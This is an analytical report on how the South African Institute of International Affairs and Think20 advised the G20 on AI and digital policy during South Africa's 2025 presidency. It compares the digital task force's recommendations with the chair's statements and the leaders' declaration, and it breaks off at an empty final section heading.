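# The South African Institute of International Affairs, Think20 and AI governance in South Africa's 2025 G20 presidency

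## SAIIA's record in the G20 and its role in Think20 in 2025

The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) is a public policy think tank in Johannesburg. In 2025 it was one of three South African institutes that ran Think20 (T20), the official channel through which think tanks and research institutes advise the G20, a forum of large economies. South Africa was the first African country to hold the G20 presidency, from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025. During its presidency it set up a task force of G20 governments on artificial intelligence (AI), data governance and innovation, while Think20 had a task force of researchers working on digital policy. It is hard to establish how much the researchers' advice influenced what the governments agreed.

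### The institute

SAIIA traces its origins to discussions at the Versailles peace conference after the First World War and its formal founding to Cape Town in 1934. From the mid-1940s it moved north, eventually into Jan Smuts House at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, a building it shared with the university's international relations department until 1983. Today it publishes peer-reviewed research, hosts policy events and trains young researchers.

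The institute calls itself independent, which in its own history means independent of party politics. It still relies on governments for money. *Core Funders* lists two, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation of Germany and Sweden's development agency. SAIIA's project donors, many of them linked to older work, include the European Union, the US State Department and South Africa's planning department. Britain's former aid ministry paid for the second phase of the programme under which SAIIA did its early G20 research. A G20 government was therefore paying for work meant to bring African views to the G20, though that doesn't discredit the research.

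SAIIA's *Our Programmes* lists five research programmes: African governance and diplomacy, climate and natural resources, economic resilience, foreign policy, and a futures programme on emerging issues. None is devoted to digital policy or AI. The listed projects closest to technology cover green hydrogen, electric mobility, nuclear applications and the skills young people will need.

### How the G20 makes its texts

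Finance ministers and central bank governors first met as the G20 in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Heads of state and government began meeting in 2008, during the global financial crisis. The G20's members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which together account for roughly 80% of world GDP and 60% of the world's population, according to the *G20@20 Review* (2025) of South Africa's G20 Presidency. South Africa was the only African member until the African Union joined in 2023, under India's presidency. The African Union is the only member ever added. It previously had observer status, as SAIIA notes in *The G20*.

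The G20 presidency passes to a different member each year. The holder sets the agenda, chairs the meetings and hosts the summit. The work is divided into two tracks, one for finance ministries and central banks and one, the Sherpa Track, for nearly everything else, including digital policy. A sherpa is the official who negotiates for a leader before the summit. In 2025 the G20 had 21 working groups, 15 of them in the Sherpa Track. In those 15, officials from the relevant ministries discuss the technical details with guest countries and international organisations. A working group's year often ends with a meeting of ministers. The sherpas oversee the negotiations throughout and do the preparatory work for the declaration that leaders adopt at the summit.

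All members have to agree to that declaration, as the Institute for Economic Justice explains in *What is the G20* (2025). There is no vote, so one government's objection can be enough to keep a phrase out, and vague wording is more likely to survive than precise wording. If members cannot agree, the chair can still publish a summary in its own name, called a chair's statement, but this commits no other member.

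Even an agreed declaration has no legal force. The G20 has no charter or treaty, and no permanent secretariat to follow up on commitments. In the presidency's survey of members, 35% said the G20 had not been effective in carrying out earlier commitments. Some members defended the arrangement, arguing that governments agree to as much as they do because the commitments are not binding.

Continuity between presidencies is also weak. The past, present and next presidencies form a "troika" meant to carry work over from year to year, but fewer than half of members thought it was effective at following up on past commitments. A new presidency can drop most of what its predecessor began. The United States, which holds the 2026 presidency, has cut the structure to four working groups.

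South Africa added three temporary task forces to the G20's standing working groups and handled AI through one of them, the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development (the "G20 AI Task Force"). Only 30% of members rated such task forces an effective format, and several wanted them only in exceptional circumstances. The G20 AI Task Force consisted of governments and was separate from Think20's Task Force 2, a group of researchers working on digital transformation who could only advise.

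### What an engagement group can do

Think20 is one of the G20's engagement groups, the recognised bodies through which people outside government present their views to the G20. There were 13 at the start of South Africa's presidency, including groups for business, labour, women, cities and supreme courts. G20 South Africa explained in *The G20 is made up of 13 Engagement Groups* that each group develops its positions independently and sends its recommendations to the leaders through the Sherpa Track. South Africa also promised a meeting between the groups and the sherpas before the summit.

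Under that procedure, a group can present an idea to officials early enough for one of them to use it, but it has no seat in the negotiations and governments don't have to reply. A government may then take the idea into a working group as its own, which makes its origin very difficult to trace. Similar wording in a think-tank paper and a G20 declaration is therefore weak evidence of influence, particularly where the host government had announced the same priority before the think tanks began work.

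Members seem to value Think20 more than the process for consulting engagement groups as a whole. When the presidency asked them which groups made the most valuable contributions, 80% named Think20, second only to the business group at 95%. Yet only 25% considered the current way of consulting the groups effective. Several complained that the groups' priorities did not match the presidency's, and many wanted the groups to work earlier and more closely with the official working groups.

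SAIIA was one of three "knowledge partners" that supported the review, with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group, so it had some interest in a good score for Think20. But the survey answers came from 20 of the 21 members, and one of the two results is not flattering. A more important limitation is that members answered between 9 May and 16 June 2025, before Think20 had presented its recommendations for the year. The 80% therefore reflects Think20's general reputation and can't be read as approval of anything it said about AI in 2025.

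### SAIIA's G20 work before 2025

SAIIA dates its G20 work to 2012, when think tanks created Think20 during Mexico's presidency and SAIIA became a founding member. That year, SAIIA and a law unit at the University of Pretoria started a programme called Global Economic Governance and Africa to build a community of African researchers who knew the G20's subjects. A second phase, with the consultancies DNA Economics and Tutwa Consulting, ran from 2016 to 2019 and focused on infrastructure finance, trade and tax transparency.

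The programme's work on illicit financial flows, meaning money that people earn, move or use illegally across borders, is SAIIA's best claim to have influenced the G20. SAIIA says this research informed the South African government's presentations to the G20's Development Working Group and to the leaders' summit in 2016, then contributed to a World Customs Organisation action plan and was acknowledged at the 2017 summit. This account is plausible, though no outside assessment accompanies it. Notably, the research reached the G20 through a government that already had a seat in the working group, and then through an international organisation with its own mandate, rather than through Think20.

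Inside Think20, SAIIA worked first on Africa and later on development. It co-chaired the "Cooperation with Africa" task force under the German, Argentine and Japanese presidencies of 2017, 2018 and 2019, and in 2017 it set up the T20 Africa Standing Group with what is now the German Institute of Development and Sustainability (IDOS), to bring African voices into G20 discussions. The separate Africa task force ended in 2019. After that, SAIIA explains in *The T20*, African issues moved into the thematic task forces. Its chief executive, Elizabeth Sidiropoulos, co-chaired task forces on development and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals under Saudi Arabia in 2020, Italy in 2021 and India in 2023. (SAIIA's timeline of its G20 work labels some of these years differently; the presidencies are the same.)

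During Brazil's presidency in 2024, the institute saw more closely how a host runs the process. Sidiropoulos sat on the Brazilian Think20's international advisory board, and part of her job was to make the G20 and Brazil's priorities better known among South African researchers. Alex Benkenstein, who heads SAIIA's climate and natural resources programme, co-chaired work on climate finance and technology transfer.

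SAIIA's account of its own G20 work does not mention AI, data or digital infrastructure, although the G20 welcomed a set of AI principles in 2019, when SAIIA was co-chairing the Africa task force. Its credentials for 2025 were its experience of the G20 process and its network of African and foreign think tanks, so expertise on AI would have to come from elsewhere.

SAIIA also sets out how it expects its work to have an effect. It draws on the political scientist John Kingdon's argument that an issue gets onto the agenda when a recognised problem, a workable policy and favourable politics come together. A think tank can supply the policy and help define the problem, but it has little control over the politics. One of SAIIA's stated assumptions is that G20 leaders are receptive to think tanks. The 25% figure suggests that this assumption is shaky, at least for the formal channel.

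### Running Think20 in 2025

South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) appointed SAIIA to the Think20 organising committee in August 2024. G20 South Africa's *DIRCO Appoints Prominent Think Tanks to Lead the T20* (2024) made the appointment public on 21 November, ten days before the presidency began. The other two appointees were the Institute for Global Dialogue, a foreign policy think tank associated with the University of South Africa, and the Institute for Pan-African Thought and Conversation at the University of Johannesburg. The announcement already listed "digital transformation" among the presidency's priorities, so the researchers did not originate it as a Think20 subject.

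The three institutes invited 120 experts from around the world, deliberately emphasising Africa and the rest of the Global South, and divided them among five task forces on trade and investment, digital transformation, development finance, the Sustainable Development Goals, and climate and energy. The task forces oversaw 110 policy briefs. Each task force then summarised its conclusions in a statement with a diagnosis and a short list of recommendations. The five statements form the communiqué, Think20's joint advice to the G20. A separate advisory council wrote strategic notes for the presidency.

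During the drafting, Think20 held an Inception Conference, a Midterm Conference and a high-level dialogue on Africa, which took place in Pretoria on 29 April 2025. Alvin Botes (2025, *G20 High-Level African Dialogue of the Think 20 (T20)*) spoke at the dialogue as deputy foreign minister. Outside Think20, SAIIA, the UN's development programme (UNDP, 2025) and the African Union's development agency convened a session in Addis Ababa on 27 March for African diplomats on how to engage with the G20.

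The heads of the three institutes presented the communiqué to the sherpas at their third meeting, in Sun City, on 26 June 2025. T20 South Africa (2025) described this as an attempt to help shape the Leaders' Declaration, which was at least possible because the summit was still almost five months away. The organisers again presented a final communiqué at the Think20 summit in Johannesburg on 13 and 14 November, little more than a week before the leaders met, which would have left very little time for any new advice to have an effect.

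Digital policy competed for attention with four other subjects. In South African press coverage of the June text, the Mail & Guardian's *G20 think tanks call for an overhaul of IMF and World Bank* (2025) led with the recommendations on finance. After its November summit, T20 South Africa thanked corporate sponsors including Amazon Web Services, a big seller of cloud computing with an obvious stake in digital rules. Yet in the communiqué, the digital task force called for accountability for the environmental impact of highly concentrated AI markets, a demand one would not expect to come from such a sponsor.

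### Who worked on which subject

The T20 South Africa (2025) communiqué lists the members of each task force and their employers. The table shows the members from the three convening institutes.

| Task force | Institute for Global Dialogue | Institute for Pan-African Thought and Conversation | SAIIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and investment | Arina Muresan | none | none |
| Digital transformation | Ashraf Patel, Mikatekiso Kubayi, Tlhompho Shikwambane | none | none |
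| Development finance | none | Siphumelele Duma, Nompumelelo Ndawonde | Daniel Bradlow (joint affiliation with the University of Pretoria) |
| Sustainable Development Goals | none | Siphumelele Duma, Nompumelelo Ndawonde | none |
| Climate and energy | none | none | Alex Benkenstein, Jordan Mc Lean |

Everyone in the table except Bradlow also appears in the communiqué's list of the Think20 secretariat. The most likely explanation is that each convening institute lent secretariat staff to support one or two task forces, and that Bradlow, listed as a co-chair, took part as an expert in his own right. SAIIA took climate, where it had a research programme and had co-chaired work under Brazil. The Institute for Global Dialogue took digital policy. The substance of the digital policy work came largely from people outside the three institutes, such as Alison Gillwald, founding director of the research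 institute Research ICT Africa and a co-chair of the task force.

There is no sign that anyone at SAIIA wrote the digital text, although the membership list isn't a full record of who contributed, and someone from the institute may well have read or edited it. SAIIA's chief executive signed the preamble to the whole communiqué with the other two directors, and the shared secretariat handled publications, communications and events for all five subjects. The institute's part in the advice on AI was therefore to convene, by helping to choose the experts, run the process and take the result to the sherpas.

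The organisers' own claims are consistent with this. *South Africa's T20 Presidency*, published by T20 South Africa in the foreign ministry's magazine in December 2025, described the climate task force's work on critical minerals as "directly linked" to a minerals framework that the G20 presidency produced. It listed data governance among Think20's significant recommendations but made no comparable claim about G20 action on AI, even though organisers would be expected to emphasise their achievements in such a magazine.

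## What Think20's digital task force advised on AI

Three researchers chaired the digital task force: Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, a digital policy institute in Cape Town; Teki Akuetteh, who co-founded and runs the Africa Digital Rights Hub in Ghana; and Stephanie Diepeveen of ODI Global, a think tank in London. T20 South Africa lists 17 other members, from a few international bodies and institutions in Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa. Only Stephanie Ifayemi, of the Partnership on AI, came from an organisation that works mainly on AI. Most of the others study internet access, data rights, finance or foreign policy. The group treated AI as one part of a wider problem of digital inequality.

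The task force worded its guiding question in two ways. On its web page, T20 South Africa's *Digital Transformation*, the question is how to "transform the digital and data economy" to correct an uneven spread of harms and opportunities. In the communiqué, it is how to use "aspects of digital and data ecosystems" to transform economies. The task force's diagnosis is closer to the first version, which treats the digital economy as the thing that needs changing, while its recommendations are closer to the second, which treats it as a tool.

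### The diagnosis

The task force starts with who is offline and why. Governments have mostly treated this as a supply problem and responded by building network infrastructure. The task force accepts that supply problems persist but argues that the barriers in Africa are increasingly on the demand side: cost, weak digital skills, little schooling and a lack of content in local languages. Another mast doesn't help someone who already has a mobile signal but can't afford to use it. Since income and education largely determine these barriers, the group concludes that a telecoms regulator can't remove them alone.

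The argument is plausible, but the communiqué gives no figures to support it, so readers can't tell how many people each barrier affects or how much this varies between countries. The task force itself calls the African evidence limited. Some of that evidence comes from Gillwald's own institute, Research ICT Africa. *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda* describes the institute's After Access surveys as the only nationally representative demand-side surveys in Africa. The argument is about using the internet and applies less well to building AI, where a shortage of computing power is plainly a supply problem.

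The second part of the diagnosis concerns digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared systems that public and private services run on, such as those for identity, payments and data exchange. Das, Waweru and Kedia (2025), in *The DPI Approach to Building Accessible and Resilient Health Systems*, give the example of Brazil's national health data network, which shares patients' histories so that clinics don't have to repeat tests. Earlier G20 presidencies endorsed DPI to speed up development and include marginalised people. The task force warns that it can do the opposite where networks are patchy, digital skills are weak and designers haven't adapted the system to its users. If a welfare office moves its services onto such a system, people without a phone or the skills to use one may get worse service than before, while everyone else's improves.

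The task force therefore wants DPI to work offline and in several languages, with a person on hand to help. It also wants institutions strong enough to resist anti-competitive and extractive behaviour, and new ways of looking after data, such as data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it concerns. These points matter for AI because governments are extending DPI to it. The group concedes that little research exists on what DPI does in practice. Das and colleagues add that public sectors in many poorer countries lack the technical staff to build and run these systems and so depend on outside help, a constraint the task force mentions only in general terms.

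The third part covers AI under "emerging technologies", alongside digital currencies, quantum computing and labour platforms. The task force objects that a few companies and countries receive most of the investment while countries in the "Global Majority" face structural barriers. It wants policymakers to consider the whole value chain, from mining the minerals in the hardware to the distribution of production and labour. A law that covers only the finished AI product would leave out miners and the people who label training data, and Africa supplies a good deal of both kinds of work. A country with such a law could have AI systems that work as they should and still receive little of the money.

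The task force also wants to add rights to risk-based AI rules, which sort AI systems by the harm they might do and put heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. It says little about why such rules are insufficient, but the rest of its diagnosis suggests a reason. A risk assessment can establish whether a credit-scoring system discriminates, for example, without addressing whether people have any say over the data behind it or any share in the benefits. The task force wants broader development programmes alongside the rules because, it says, rights are of little use to people who can't exercise them. It doesn't specify which rights should apply to which systems, so a regulator would have to work out most of that.

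### The five recommendations

The task force addressed all five of its recommendations to the G20. The table sets out how far each goes.

| Recommendation | Who should act | How specific it is | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund digital statistics and analysis | The G20 should "drive efforts"; no funder named | Identifies a precise gap in African data; gives no sum or deadline | Indirect: inequality limits what AI can achieve |
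| Develop integrated data governance frameworks | The G20 should support national and regional frameworks | States principles and calls for a review of existing institutions; names no model law or body | Direct: governance should cover AI value chains |
| Take a "people-first" approach to DPI and emerging technologies | The G20 should extend its earlier endorsements | Lists offline, multilingual and assisted options; sets no standard | Partial: AI is one of the emerging technologies |
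| Strengthen protections for platform workers | The G20 should work with multilateral organisations | Lists particular labour and data rights; names no treaty | Direct but narrow: algorithms that monitor workers |
| Harmonise the governance of digital currencies | The G20 should develop the rules | States aims such as financial stability and consumer protection; drafts no rules | None |

The recommendation on statistics has the clearest factual basis. According to the task force, most African countries lack the basic indicators that the UN's statistical system requires for measuring progress on the Sustainable Development Goals' technology targets. Without these indicators, a government can't tell whom its digital policy is failing. The recommendation would also help fund the kind of research that Gillwald's institute does, so it matters who proposed it, but this is hardly a reason to reject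 it.

The task force says most about AI in its discussion of data governance. It argues that rules on data should both protect privacy and correct the uneven distribution of opportunities that come from data. It wants the benefits of AI to reach everyone involved in digital work, including people far down the value chain, but does not say how. A tax, a licence fee, a minimum wage and a requirement to share data would all fit the wording, and each would face different opponents among G20 members.

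The advice on platform workers is narrower and easier to put into practice, because a labour ministry could turn each request into a rule. The task force asks for minimum wages, collective bargaining, a worker's right to take their data from one platform to another, and transparency about the algorithms that platforms use to monitor people. Digital labour platforms increased from 142 in 2010 to 777 in 2020, according to an International Labour Organization (ILO) count cited in T20 South Africa's *Fair Work in the Platform Economy and AI Supply Chain*, one of the task force's policy briefs.

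Yet this recommendation is missing from the short version that Think20 prepared for the G20. T20 South Africa's *T20 High-Level Recommendations* (2025), dated 20 June and headed as the communiqué presented to the G20, includes only three of the five digital recommendations. It omits the ones on platform workers and digital currencies, as well as the passage on AI value chains, including the demand that concentrated AI markets be held accountable for their environmental impact. It mentions AI only twice, briefly, as an example of an advanced technology.

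The organisers probably cut recommendations for length. They also reduced the trade task force's seven recommendations to three, and they promised to publish the full statements on Think20's website. But sherpas have a lot to read, and an official who read only the summary would not have learned that the digital task force had a position on AI labour or AI's environmental harm. Research ICT Africa's description of the outcome also lists only the three digital recommendations kept in the summary.

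The timing may also have limited African contributions. Research ICT Africa (2025) held a Think20 side event on 18 June with two networks that work on AI and digital development in Africa, aiming to produce a "unified message" for the G20. It says the event led to a formal statement for Think20 to consider. The short version is dated 20 June, two days after the event.

### What the task force left out

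The digital statement's most obvious gap is that it doesn't mention computing power, or compute. Developers need compute to train and run AI models, and without access to it African researchers depend on whatever foreign companies choose to sell them. The statement also doesn't include a sum of money for anything, although the diagnosis refers to the need for public financing models. By contrast, the G20's business group planned to connect a billion people by 2030, as Le Roux (2025) reported in *Bridging the digital divide with ambitious plan to connect a billion people*. A target like that can turn out to be unrealistic, but officials can at least check later whether they met it.

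The task force also says nothing about the safety of advanced models, including testing them before release, reporting serious incidents and preventing misuse. It may have seen these as problems for the few countries where companies develop such models. But people in African countries use the same models, and their regulators have less capacity to deal with failures.

Other contributors to Think20 did raise both subjects. *From digital dependence to digital sovereignty*, a T20 South Africa commentary of 4 September, called for affordable computing power, for models trained in African languages, and for governments to treat safety as urgently as patents and performance. It also warned that AI agents, which can act on their own, make it harder to trace responsibility where regulatory capacity is still developing. Think20 published the piece as the author's own view, more than two months after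 the sherpas had received the recommendations.

### Policy briefs on AI

The task force drew on policy briefs by outside researchers as well as its own members. IT for Change, an Indian research organisation whose executive director, Anita Gurumurthy, sat on the task force, says the briefs and contributions from the sub-theme leaders shaped the recommendations. Think20 published several of the briefs only in November, but at least some existed much earlier. The brief by Das and colleagues, for instance, says its sources were consulted in April and May 2025.

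*Information Integrity and AI Regulation* (Colomina, Gonzalez and García, 2025) is about disinformation. Carme Colomina works at the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs, and her co-authors work at Mexican institutions. They argue that AI makes it cheap to produce false content at scale, which undermines people's right to reliable information. They review the growing number of national and regional responses, from content oversight to media literacy programmes, and find them fragmented. Their main proposal is a high-level G20 task force on AI and information integrity. They also want algorithmic transparency from online intermediaries and hate speech rules that follow international human rights standards.

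The evidence here is a survey of policies, which can show that governments have responded differently to disinformation but not which responses reduce it. The ISS, a South African security research institute, reported that it was difficult to get information integrity onto the agenda during South Africa's presidency. Campaigners from the M20, a media initiative, could cite only one high-level presentation on deepfakes, at a workshop in June. None of the digital task force's five recommendations covers disinformation.

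In *Transparency for Trust*, a more ambitious brief, Oliveira, Veiga and colleagues (2025) at the University of São Paulo and Goethe University Frankfurt argue that a few rich countries and their companies set the rules on AI, and that poorer countries then import rules unsuited to their laws, languages and institutions. They say that less than 10% of the world's AI governance frameworks originate in the Global South, but give no source.

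They propose two new instruments. The first is a Global Governance Monitoring System, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A G20 expert group would define its mandate and funding, and the system would then score countries' AI rules against common indicators and publish annual reports and alerts about particular harms. The second is an index of how transparent, fair and culturally inclusive AI systems are. A task force with equal numbers of experts from the Global North and South would test the index on large language models.

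Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. They expect states to resist monitoring and to argue over the indicators. They also note that companies might use a good score for publicity without changing anything, and that transparency conflicts with keeping a model's workings proprietary. The comparison with the IPCC is also imperfect, because the IPCC assesses research on climate change and does not grade governments on their compliance with rules. A body that graded governments would need much more political support, which it is unlikely to get from the G20, whose own commitments aren't binding.

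*Unlocking AI Capacity in Low and Middle Income Countries (LMICs)* (Kerimi, 2025) covers compute and funding. Danil Kerimi, whose affiliations include the CyberBRICS project and the Technical University of Munich, argues that neither market forces nor waiting for countries to catch up will close the gap in AI capacity in an acceptable time. Poorer countries usually start with donor-funded cloud computing, often hosted abroad. As their AI sectors mature, they want their own infrastructure for reasons of cost and control. If they spend everything on services from the largest cloud companies, little remains for local firms and public institutions.

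Kerimi proposes a global financing mechanism, aligned with the UN, that would combine public and private money. It would also count contributions in kind, such as data, computing power and experts' time, as capital, and the G20 would agree on how to value them. Funders could also promise in advance to buy a certain amount of computing power, which would give suppliers a reason to build where demand is still uncertain. Shared regional hubs would then offer computing power and multilingual datasets under local governance.

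This is the most practical of the three briefs on the subject the task force neglected, but the value of donations would be contentious. A cloud company that donated computing time would have an incentive to overvalue it, and the donation might tie the recipient to the company's services. Kerimi recognises the risk of lock-in and wants donors to coordinate. Kerimi estimates that AI capacity needs billions in investment.

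None of the three proposals appears in the communiqué, most likely because a short statement had to accommodate many briefs and many members, which favours general principles over new institutions. Think20 also stated in a disclaimer on its briefs that they present the writers' views, so a proposal in a brief is not a Think20 position.

SAIIA staff wrote none of these three briefs, and none lists an author at an African institution. African researchers contributed to other briefs. Jonas Kgomo of South Africa's Equiano Institute and six others wrote a brief on people's control over their data, Mishra, Nicole and colleagues (2025), *Catalysing Positive Digital Infrastructure Innovation*. Rob Floyd, a task force member, and colleagues from Ghana and Kenya wrote about expanding DPI in Bayuo, Miliza and Floyd (2025), *Scaling Digital Public Infrastructure for Transformative Development*. Fasica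 Gebrekidan, a content moderator and researcher with the Data Workers' Inquiry in Kenya, co-wrote a brief on data workers in AI value chains, which IT for Change seems to have submitted to the trade task force. These briefs list no SAIIA authors either. Think20 produced 110 briefs, so someone at the institute may have written on a digital subject, but its visible role in the AI briefs was as one of the three convenors that published them.

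### Disagreements behind the communiqué

Members of the task force later wrote a longer paper, *Towards Equitable and Inclusive Digital Futures*, to accompany the communiqué. Research ICT Africa's *Reflections from the Think20 Task Force on Digital Transformation* describes it as a record of the group's wider debates and "points of tension". In that description, Research ICT Africa doesn't identify who disagreed with whom. It emphasises the regulation of emerging technologies, public value and data rights, and quotes the members' hope that African experience will produce both a "development-oriented agenda" and rules that reduce systemic risk. Those aims can conflict, since a rule that keeps a risky system out of a country may also delay a useful one.

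The differences are easier to see in a joint statement with the Labour 20 (L20), the G20's engagement group for trade unions. Research ICT Africa co-hosted a workshop for unionists and researchers on 27 September 2025. According to its *RIA co-hosts T20/L20 workshop on inclusive digital transformation and labour* (2025), the speakers included Tapiwa Chinembire, who presented the institute's findings on platform work, and Paola Tubaro and Adio Dinika, who had studied platform workers in East Africa.

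In T20 South Africa's *Outcomes Statement* (2025), the participants went well beyond the communiqué. They rejected companies' attempts to avoid regulation through "self-regulation" or "ethics", whereas the task force had complained only of weak accountability. They also said that people had already begun to lose their jobs to AI, which the digital task force's statement didn't mention, and put the need for a basic income grant on their research agenda. They thought companies should pay for retraining and for the harm that layoffs cause, and that workers should share in productivity gains through measures such as shorter hours. They also named an ILO convention on decent work in the platform economy, where the task force had referred only vaguely to multilateral organisations.

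They also criticised the G20 itself, saying its digital economy processes fail to put workers' concerns at the centre. Such criticism is harder for Think20 to make in a communiqué meant to persuade G20 governments.

The two texts differ on data. The workshop participants objected that workers and communities give up their data for free while large corporations profit, but they also supported open datasets of African data. These would help African researchers who can't afford to collect their own data. The same corporations could also use the datasets unless the terms of use prevented it, and they have far more computing power to do so. The task force had already warned in the communiqué that systems should be equitable rather than merely "open". Neither group settled who should be able to use African data, or on what terms.

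The joint statement represents the views of the people at the workshop, not necessarily those of all 20 task force members. The participants proposed a joint L20 and T20 working group on AI and labour rights to continue the work, and wanted their conclusions to go to the G20's digital economy and employment working groups. The leaders' summit was only eight weeks away, which left little time for this. They also directed their conclusions to the ILO's 2026 conference, where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards and where the end of South Africa's presidency would matter less.

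## What the G20 adopted on AI, compared with the advice

South Africa had its own plans for digital policy before Think20 gave it any advice. The presidency set them out in an issue note for the G20's Digital Economy Working Group, the officials who negotiate digital policy. The note is undated but was probably written at the start of the process, since the presidency was still looking for local research partners. Think20 can at most have reinforced ideas that were already in the note.

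### The presidency's first plans

The note has four priorities: connectivity, digital public infrastructure, small businesses, and "equitable, inclusive and just" AI. On AI, the presidency was most concerned with data. Developers train algorithms on datasets that leave out most Africans, and the presidency strongly linked this gap to unequal results. It wanted more inclusive data, human rights safeguards, more transparent algorithms, and access for countries to "processing capabilities" (compute). Its planned products were more modest, and included workshops on inequality and on deepfakes, a toolkit for reducing AI-related inequality, and guidelines on giving researchers and small firms access to data.

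Much of the note resembles what Think20's digital task force later recommended. The presidency observed that many poorer countries have broadband coverage of over 90% but too few users to bring wider economic benefits, citing cost and skills as reasons. It complained that missing indicators make it hard to measure progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, and planned a workshop on modernising statistics. It also argued that data policy should correct an uneven distribution of opportunities as well as prevent harm. The task force gave almost the same justification for its recommendation on data governance.

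This is most likely because both drew on the same body of African research, some of it by Research ICT Africa. Either way, the think tanks were partly recommending to the presidency what it already believed, while the other G20 members still needed persuading.

### Why the ministers issued chair's statements

Two groups of officials worked on AI. The Digital Economy Working Group had it as one of four subjects, while the new G20 AI Task Force was supposed to coordinate work on it across the whole G20. In *3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*, deputy communications minister Mondli Gungubele called the task force a "nerve centre" that would track AI in every working group, from tourism to health, and make the wording consistent. He named two main products, the AI for Africa Initiative and the Technology Policy Assistance Facility (TPAF), and still expected the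 ministers to agree on a declaration.

The G20's digital ministers did not adopt a joint declaration, and Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* (2025) explains what happened in the digital working group. Officials met in Cape Town from 22 to 25 September to go through a draft declaration paragraph by paragraph. The United States did not attend in person. In a virtual statement at the start, it objected to substantial parts of the text, said it saw little value in negotiating it line by line, and recommended that South Africa issue it in its own name. The other delegations continued and agreed on a text. At the ministers' meeting on 29 September, the US representative "effectively vetoed" it, and South Africa published it as a chair's statement.

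By then, negotiators had weakened the text. Research ICT Africa had contributed to an original draft with stronger language on marginalised communities, human rights and the representation of the Global South. Negotiators replaced much of this with phrases from earlier presidencies, which were easier for everyone to accept. South Africa made these concessions to reach a consensus, but did not get one. When the declaration became a chair's statement, there was no opportunity to restore the stronger language.

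The ministers responsible for the G20 AI Task Force met the next day, and that meeting also ended in a chair's statement. The same US objection is the most likely reason, although Research ICT Africa's account covers only the digital ministers' meeting. Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) blames the failure on unnamed "key G20 Member States".

The outcome on AI was not unusual for South Africa's presidency. In a list available as the G20 Research Group's *Successes of South Africa's G20 Presidency (Highlights)* (2025), the country's foreign ministry counted twelve ministerial meetings that ended in chair's statements and nine that produced negotiated documents. After the finance ministers failed to agree on a communiqué in February 2025, an official quoted in TimesLIVE's *G20 meeting of finance ministers ends with no communique absent delegates* (2025) said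 that joint texts had been difficult to achieve since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### The AI Task Force's statement

The G20's short *Chair's Statement* of 30 September 2025 supports the use of AI in public services and cooperation on research. It calls for datasets in indigenous and local languages, with fair remuneration and respect for local ownership. It also affirms that each jurisdiction may regulate AI as it sees fit, within international law. An annex on data governance encourages technology companies to contribute to national AI development in places where they extract value from data. This is probably the closest any official text comes to the digital task force's argument about who benefits from AI.

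Small changes in wording suggest that some members were distancing themselves. In the digital ministers' statement of 29 September, "the G20 members" took part in a workshop on deepfakes, but an almost identical sentence from the next day refers to "some G20 members".

The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, backed the statement at the meeting. It said the G20 AI Task Force had addressed priorities championed by the G20's developing members and had echoed a statement on AI governance by the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes South Africa. So governments were also making the same demands through BRICS, where Think20 has no role.

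### How the leaders' declaration passed

The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and Argentina had reservations about the text. Under the G20's usual rule, either could have blocked a declaration. South Africa still insisted on one, as the Mail & Guardian reported, and accepted weaker language on climate and gender to keep the other members' support.

The fullest account of how it succeeded is *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World* (Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank. The sherpas added 23 hours of negotiation to the end of their final meetings. Because the United States was absent, they opened the declaration with "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg", so that it represents only the leaders present. Argentina got a chance to state its objections at the summit.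 The leaders adopted the text on 22 November, the first day of the two-day summit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025).

The US boycott may have made agreement on AI easier. A US representative blocked the text at the digital ministers' meeting in September, and none was present in November to do the same. But the United States, home to many of the most powerful AI companies, has agreed to none of the declaration's language on AI, and it took over the G20 presidency nine days after the declaration was adopted.

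### What the leaders agreed on AI

AI has its own section in the declaration, paragraphs 44 to 47 of 122. In the first, the G20 (2025) leaders welcome the work of the G20 AI Task Force and commend South Africa. In the second, they reaffirm the G20's 2019 AI principles and promise to work for international cooperation that shares the benefits of AI equitably and reduces its risks. They also list what countries must address to make AI trustworthy, including human rights, transparency, safety, human oversight and bias. Data governance is in the section's title, but apart from the task force's name it appears in the text only once, as the last item on that list. Deepfakes and disinformation, which both chair's statements discuss at some length, are missing.

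The two remaining paragraphs deal with the TPAF and the AI for Africa Initiative. The sentence on compute best shows how the text changed between September and November. It begins "We will promote access to computing power in African countries" in the chair's statement, which became "We encourage the promotion of access to computing power in African countries" in the declaration. The rest of the sentence, on talent, datasets and infrastructure, is the same in both.

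In the first version, "we" promise to promote African compute, whereas the second only expresses a wish that somebody else, unnamed, should do it. A government that did nothing about African compute would break the first and could still claim to have kept the second. The change is a loss, but a smaller one than it seems, because the stronger promise was in a chair's statement and committed only South Africa, while the leaders gave the weaker wording much broader support. The "we" is probably left over from a draft that all the ministers were meant to sign. Neither version specifies how much computing power Africa should get, who should pay for it or who should own the machines, so it would have been hard to check whether anyone had kept even the stronger promise.

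The leaders' declaration gave the AI for Africa Initiative stronger support than the chair's statement had, and the TPAF weaker support. The leaders "welcome" the launch of the Initiative, which the chair's statement "acknowledged". They "note" the TPAF, which the chair's statement "welcomed". In diplomatic texts, noting something means recording that it exists without approving of it. The chair's statement also envisaged that the TPAF would help countries write AI policies that respect human rights and serve the public interest. The declaration's description of the TPAF leaves out human rights and says it helps countries by "drawing on global experiences and research". The leaders didn't reject the principle, since they mention human rights elsewhere in the section.

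### How the two initiatives are meant to work

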